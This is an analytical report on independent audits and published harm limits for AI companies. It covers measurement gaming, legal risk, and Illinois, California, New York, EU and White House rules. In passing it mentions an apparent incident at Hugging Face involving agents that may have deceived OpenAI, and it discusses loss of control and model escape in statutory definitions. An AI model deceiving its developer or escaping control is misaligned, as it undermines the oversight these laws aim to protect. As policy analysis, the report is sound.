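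This is encouraging because households can rarely switch to another water supplier, so embarrassment or fear of complaints may have been enough to motivate utilities. But the limits were already law, so a utility that broke one also had to worry about regulators, while an AI company that breaks a voluntary limit may not have to.

The results for heart surgery were worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. Among those who replied, 63 percent of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

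Doctors who disliked the reports might have exaggerated, but David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues found a similar pattern in patients' records in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the reports came out. Surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, and health outcomes worsened overall, particularly for the sickest.

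Like a surgeon and unlike a water utility, a chatbot company can turn people away. It could lower its miss rate by closing the accounts of users who often mention suicide, but those users might then get no help at all. The company should therefore have to report how many people in crisis it has cut off, and an auditor should check what the chatbot told them before they were cut off.

The repeat of the Gender Shades audit also suggests that companies respond to publicity, but that evidence comes from only five companies.

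### A licence to harm up to the line

Suppose the companionship chatbot misses 0.4 percent of 50,000 people in crisis each month, and the limit is 1 percent. The company could switch to a cheaper model that misses 0.9 percent, or 450 people instead of 200, and still announce that it had met its standard.

The usual way to keep a limit from excusing harm is to add a duty to keep reducing that harm, such as the requirement in British safety law to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). But Koessler and colleagues report that critics call this duty vague and say it causes excessive caution and holds back innovation.

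An auditor could more easily check a rule that tightens the limit automatically. If the chatbot misses 0.4 percent for a year, the limit might fall from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. But a company that expects this has a reason not to improve too quickly, since a good year would make the next one harder. A duty to explain any large deterioration, even one within the limit, would discourage the switch to the cheaper model without punishing improvement.

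### Gaming the measurement

The water utilities in Massachusetts also show how a company can meet a limit without reducing harm. Under the rule then in force, a large utility broke the limit if more than 5 percent of its samples in a month contained coliform bacteria, a sign of possible contamination. A utility with 3 such samples out of 40 was over the limit, at 7.5 percent. If it took 20 more and all were clean, it passed, at 5 percent, although the water was the same. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead found evidence that some utilities avoided violations by strategically taking extra samples.

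If auditors choose the measures and draw the samples, a company can no longer do this. The auditors would fix the number of conversations beforehand and count all of them. The company could still train its chatbot to satisfy the definition, so auditors would also need a limit on false alarms and a secret set of test conversations. They could replace some of these conversations regularly and keep enough old ones to compare one year with the next.

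The risk that a company will game a number is a good reason to distrust a single figure it collects itself, but a weaker reason to have no figure, because a company without one can describe its record however it likes.

### Accepting risks on behalf of other people

A company has a weak claim to decide alone how much risk its users and the wider public should bear, and publishing its decision doesn't strengthen that claim.

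Every release involves an implicit judgment about how much risk is acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues point out, so the company makes that decision whether or not it publishes a limit. Publishing a number lets other people object to the decision. Someone who thinks 1 percent is too high can say so and ask what it would take to reach 0.5 percent.

Regulators have the best claim to set or approve the limit, and they can consult the public first, as the US nuclear regulator did on its safety goals in 1983. They would need help from companies, which know more about what their models can do and how people use them, although governments have intelligence about possible attackers that companies lack. Until a regulator acts, a company could publish its limit as a proposal, invite comments from the people at risk and explain its response. This would be less legitimate than public approval but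 better than deciding in private.

### The Pinto memo

Company lawyers may object that a published tolerance for harm will look terrible in court. The famous example is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed cheap improvements for eight years because an internal analysis that put a dollar value on human life showed they would not be profitable.

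Mother Jones (1977) also printed the figures from a Ford memo. Preventing 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 vehicle fires at $700 each would be worth $49.5 million. The changes needed to prevent them would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in total.

Ford prepared the memo in 1973 to argue against a proposed federal rule. Ford did not use these numbers to decide that paying victims was cheaper than fixing the Pinto, as the popular story claims. The figures concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks. Overlawyered, a legal blog critical of much American litigation, summarises research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, who showed that the memo was about American cars in general. The value of a life came from the government's road safety agency.

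Ford did lose a major case over the Pinto, but the memo cannot explain the design of the car involved, which Ford built in October 1971. In May 1972 the car stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California Court of Appeal decision, sets out the evidence against Ford. Ford's crash tests had shown the fuel tank failing at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Grimshaw's at 34 to 38 miles per hour. In April 1971, Ford managers discussed a report that recommended delaying some tank protection on several models until 1976 to save $10.9 million. The passage reproduced in the judgment does not assign a dollar value to a life. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive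 damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the smaller award.

Whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous depends on which deaths one counts. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's calculation that the Pinto's overall death rate in 1975 was 8.7 percent below the average for cars of its size. But a rough comparison put its rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire about a fifth above that of similar cars. The Pinto could therefore have met a limit on all deaths while exceeding one on deaths in those collisions, the danger that made it notorious.

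### Would a published limit hurt the company in court?

Lawyers still disagree about why Ford was punished. Overlawyered argues that Ford was, in effect, punished for doing a cost-benefit calculation at all, and that any manufacturer caught doing one risks the same punishment. Schwartz saw a conflict within the law. Just before the Grimshaw verdict, California's Supreme Court had adopted a test that encourages manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits, but he thought jurors often find such weighing unconscionable.

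The judgment partly supports this fear, because the court cited evidence that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits." But the court also relied on the fact that Ford knew about a serious danger and could have fixed it cheaply. A chatbot company would be in a similar position if it knew that its crisis filter failed with teenagers but postponed an inexpensive repair because its overall miss rate was still under 1 percent.

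Keeping the limit secret would offer a company little protection in court. The 1971 report was internal, but Grimshaw's lawyers still obtained it. AI companies already measure how their models handle suicide and self-harm, so a court could learn what they knew even if they never published a limit.

A duty to keep reducing harm increases the legal risk, because the company would have to record which safeguards it rejected and what they would have cost. If it rejected only those whose cost was far out of proportion to their benefit, the records could help its defence, though they might not persuade a jury. Meeting its limit is unlikely to give the company immunity either. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that courts and regulators can find a product defective even if it meets federal safety standards, and a standard the company wrote itself deserves less weight than a federal one.

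### Loosening the limit later

A company can also publish a strict limit, receive praise for it, and then relax the limit when it becomes inconvenient. AI companies have already rewritten some of their safety promises. But banning changes would be a mistake, because the first version of a limit may use a bad definition or a test that no longer works.

Notice periods would make opportunistic changes harder. If a company has to announce a looser limit 90 days ahead, and the new limit applies only to models whose testing starts after the notice period, the company cannot use the change to pass a model that has just failed. For the following year, it could publish results under both limits so that readers can see whether a model passed only because the limit changed.

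The company should also record its reasons, the evidence for them, who approved the change and who objected. An auditor can check that the company followed this procedure and that the records are genuine, but not that the reasons are good. A company that is willing to abandon the whole policy can also ignore its notice period, unless a contract or law makes that period enforceable.

### When rivals agree on a limit

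If every company adopted the same limit, a careful one would lose less business to careless competitors. But competitors who agree to restrict their products may break antitrust law. In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

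The alleged agreement took shape largely in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so a limit that one company sets alone should be fairly safe legally. A public promise to adopt a limit if competitors do the same is riskier, because a plaintiff could call it an invitation to agree.

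Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work didn't need to wait for an exemption. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in seeking both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The headline of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports the administration's view that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

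Most antitrust experts who answered a question in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several thought courts could already handle genuine safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", by examining an agreement's actual effects on competition. Companies could also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan before adopting it. The two agencies were already updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

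One expert doubted that safety could excuse an agreement that suppresses competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected that defence. Another expert said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Large AI companies could do this by requiring tests that only they can afford. They could also agree on a lenient limit so that none of them had to compete by being safer.

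A company can avoid much of this danger if it uses the same measurement method as its rivals but chooses its own limit. An independent standards body could define a missed crisis and specify how to sample conversations, with clinicians, users and smaller companies taking part. One company might then promise a limit of 1 percent and another 0.5 percent, and customers could compare them. Lawyers would still need to check the arrangement, but the companies would have a reason to compete on safety.

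## Which audits and published limits are now required?

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of frontier developers, and its requirement starts in 2028. California and New York require these companies to publish safety frameworks, and the EU also expects outside tests of powerful models. All of them let the company choose its own limit on catastrophic risk. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but no law requires them to keep that promise.

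### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The governor signed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

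From January 2027, each large developer must register with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. From January 2028, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and commission an independent audit every year. A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The act does not set the thresholds.

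The act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A companionship chatbot that failed 60 suicidal users in separate conversations would fall outside this definition, because no single incident would have harmed more than one person.

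### What the Illinois auditor can do

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but unlike the Gujarat trial, the act does not assign auditors to companies or pay them from a central fund. The auditor must also employ or contract people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

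The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for model weights, but applying them to release records could make it hard for the auditor to compare what the company said with what it did months later. The act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants them may have to persuade the company that they are necessary.

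The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and explain any material deviation. The act does not define substantial compliance, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about a company that skipped one test in ten. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

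The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, but it does not give them a clear right to obtain one.

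### Why a vague framework makes for an easy audit

An Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, because the act requires the company to comply with it. Two companies could therefore get different audit results even if each has a model that scores 62 percent on a virology test, with filters that stop 98 percent of attacks, because their frameworks may set different limits.

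Two companies could release equally dangerous models, and only the one that made a clear promise would risk a fine. One company commits in its framework not to release a model that scores above 60 percent unless its filters stop at least 99 percent of attacks. If it releases the model anyway, the auditor has to report a deviation and the state can fine the company. The other company commits only to consider appropriate safeguards for models with significant biological skills, so it has complied if its records show that managers met and considered some.

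The first company could also avoid its filter standard by changing its framework. It has to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't have to announce the change beforehand. It could lower the standard to 98 percent on the day it releases the model, and the auditor would check only whether it had published the change on time.

The act provides some protection against empty frameworks. A company breaks the law if it leaves out one of the ten subjects or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". If those include the accountants' rule that vague expectations cannot serve as criteria, a strict auditor might refuse to give a conclusion on the second company's promise. But AI audits have no agreed standard, so a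 more lenient auditor could accept it.

### Fines and incident reports

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit, filing a misleading statement and breaking the company's own framework all count as violations. People who have been harmed cannot sue under the act.

These fines are small for the companies involved. For a developer that has only just passed the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues guess that a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit would cost at least that much, so skipping one could save a company as much as it lost on the first fine. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

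The audit report may also cost the company more than the fine. The law firm Cooley warns that the findings could become evidence in lawsuits and regulatory investigations, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. Privilege lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers, so an auditor should ask which safety records the company has sent through its lawyers. Levi and colleagues suggest holding a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. A trial could lead the company to fix those problems, but it could also show the company which audit firms are most lenient.

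Frontier developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore probably would not have qualified under this definition or California's, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

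Another duty, more relevant to that break-in, requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If this rule had applied in 2026, officials might at least have had a reason to ask about the warning signs in May.

### California and New York require publication

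California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the Illinois act. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

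SB 53 does not require an audit. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose and only required them to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. As in Illinois, a company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but outsiders have to rely on whistleblowers, journalists or the attorney general to find out.

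New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a framework, incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state. It does not require audits either. Its maximum fines match those in Illinois. Lawyers describe its scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that the act counts only disasters with at least 100 victims, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as following the same template as the California and Illinois laws. New York amended the act after passing it, which may explain the difference.

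### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California adopted two laws that regulate auditors but don't require any frontier developer to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to start selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to measure them. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

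Under an early version of SB 813, if a model certified by an approved body injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this provision. It would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but it would also have given companies with lenient certifiers legal protection as well as good publicity.

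The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators also weakened the rules on independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. It also has a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Unless the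 agency decides that this ban applies, an auditor could finish a favourable report and start negotiating for a job at the company soon afterwards.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The industry group's concern about timing is reasonable, because auditors will begin work in Illinois a year before California's registry has to open. But waiting for an international standard would leave the first audits without common rules.

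Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the bills in Illinois and California.

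### The EU asks for measurable limits

The EU's AI Act applies to smaller models than the American state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such disagreements over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation, though they may seem small.

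The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

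A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show how it does so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

The code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a limit that an outsider could test. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company normally has to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company also has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce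 the risk before going ahead with the model.

If a company decides that a score of 80 percent on a test of cyberattack skills marks the first unacceptable tier, and that the test could be wrong by 5 points, it should treat a score of 76 percent as too high. An auditor could check whether the company did so without deciding whether 80 percent was the right figure. But the company picks the test, the figure and the margin, so it could set a limit that is easy to meet, though the Commission can challenge its choice.

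Signatories send their full frameworks and reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore have a precise limit that the public never sees.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The second exception is practical because few organisations can do this work, but it also weakens the rule when evaluators are scarce.

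These evaluations are not audits of the company, because the code does not require the tester to check whether managers followed the framework when they released the model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on the safety of their most advanced AI. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to monitor them, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement creates no legal duties, though the signatories called it "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

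The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan reports that on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines, and that the White House published them that evening.

| Step | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| Safety controls | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
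| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the two may sign a contract before anyone knows which standards the auditor will apply. The company also writes those standards itself. An auditor could use that month to insist on standards precise enough to test, but the company could choose an auditor who would not insist on this.

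By early December, none of the six companies appeared to have named an auditor under the accord. Anthropic or OpenAI might present an existing arrangement with outside assessors as its audit. That would be a generous description, because most of these arrangements cover only particular risks. Some of the assessors, such as METR and Transluce, are unpaid, so it is unclear whether a company could say it had "hired" them. There is less public evidence of comparable arrangements at Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, so their choice of auditor will show more about how seriously companies take the accord.

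The task force cannot fine a company that misses a deadline. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to prove that under existing law.

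The accord could still be useful because it applies a year before the Illinois audits begin, and a company that has already hired an auditor will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical. But for now, a company can keep its promise on auditors by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor never finishes a report.

### What the federal bills would add

Members of Congress have proposed turning some of these promises into law. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and obtain a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the draft would "dramatically expand" the Illinois idea of independent audits. The draft had supporters in both parties, but the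 House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes whether a federal law should override state laws as among the most contested questions in AI policy. A single national audit would save companies from satisfying several states separately. But a federal law that overrode state laws would also remove the Illinois requirement, which would be a loss if the federal one were weaker. To avoid duplication, Illinois lets a company follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state finds that the federal audit and reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The White House accord does not seem to qualify, because it does not require anything.

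Representative Lori Trahan, who worked on the June draft, has since proposed *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Its July text defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than Illinois does. The definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the break-in at Hugging Face did not count.

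Trahan has revised the bill since July, and two rival proposals have appeared. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
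- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The power to block a model would matter more than another duty to publish, because it would give a regulator the final say on whether a risk was acceptable. The regulator would still need a criterion for acceptable risk. If Congress does not supply one, officials will have to write their own or judge each model case by case, and companies may struggle to predict the result. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

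### Everyday harms are mostly left out

None of these rules on frontier developers limits how many suicidal users a chatbot may fail to help. SB 243, a separate California law on companion chatbots, requires companies to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. But that count does not show how many users needed a referral and did not get one.

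New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act do require audits for some everyday harms, but they do not set numerical limits on them either. The table compares the rules for frontier developers and their auditors, leaving out bills that have not passed.

| Instrument | Does it require an independent audit? | Does it require a published limit? | Does it set the limit itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
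| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Partly: from 2028, companies have to describe their own capability thresholds | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Partly: companies have to describe their own thresholds | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No; they regulate auditors | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Partly: companies have to publish their own frameworks from 2027 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | No; it orders a study of licensing auditors | No | No |
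| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No; the code requires outside tests of models, with two exceptions | Partly: signatories have to define measurable tiers, but may publish only a summary or nothing | No |
| White House accord | Promised but not legally required, with no date for finishing | No | No |
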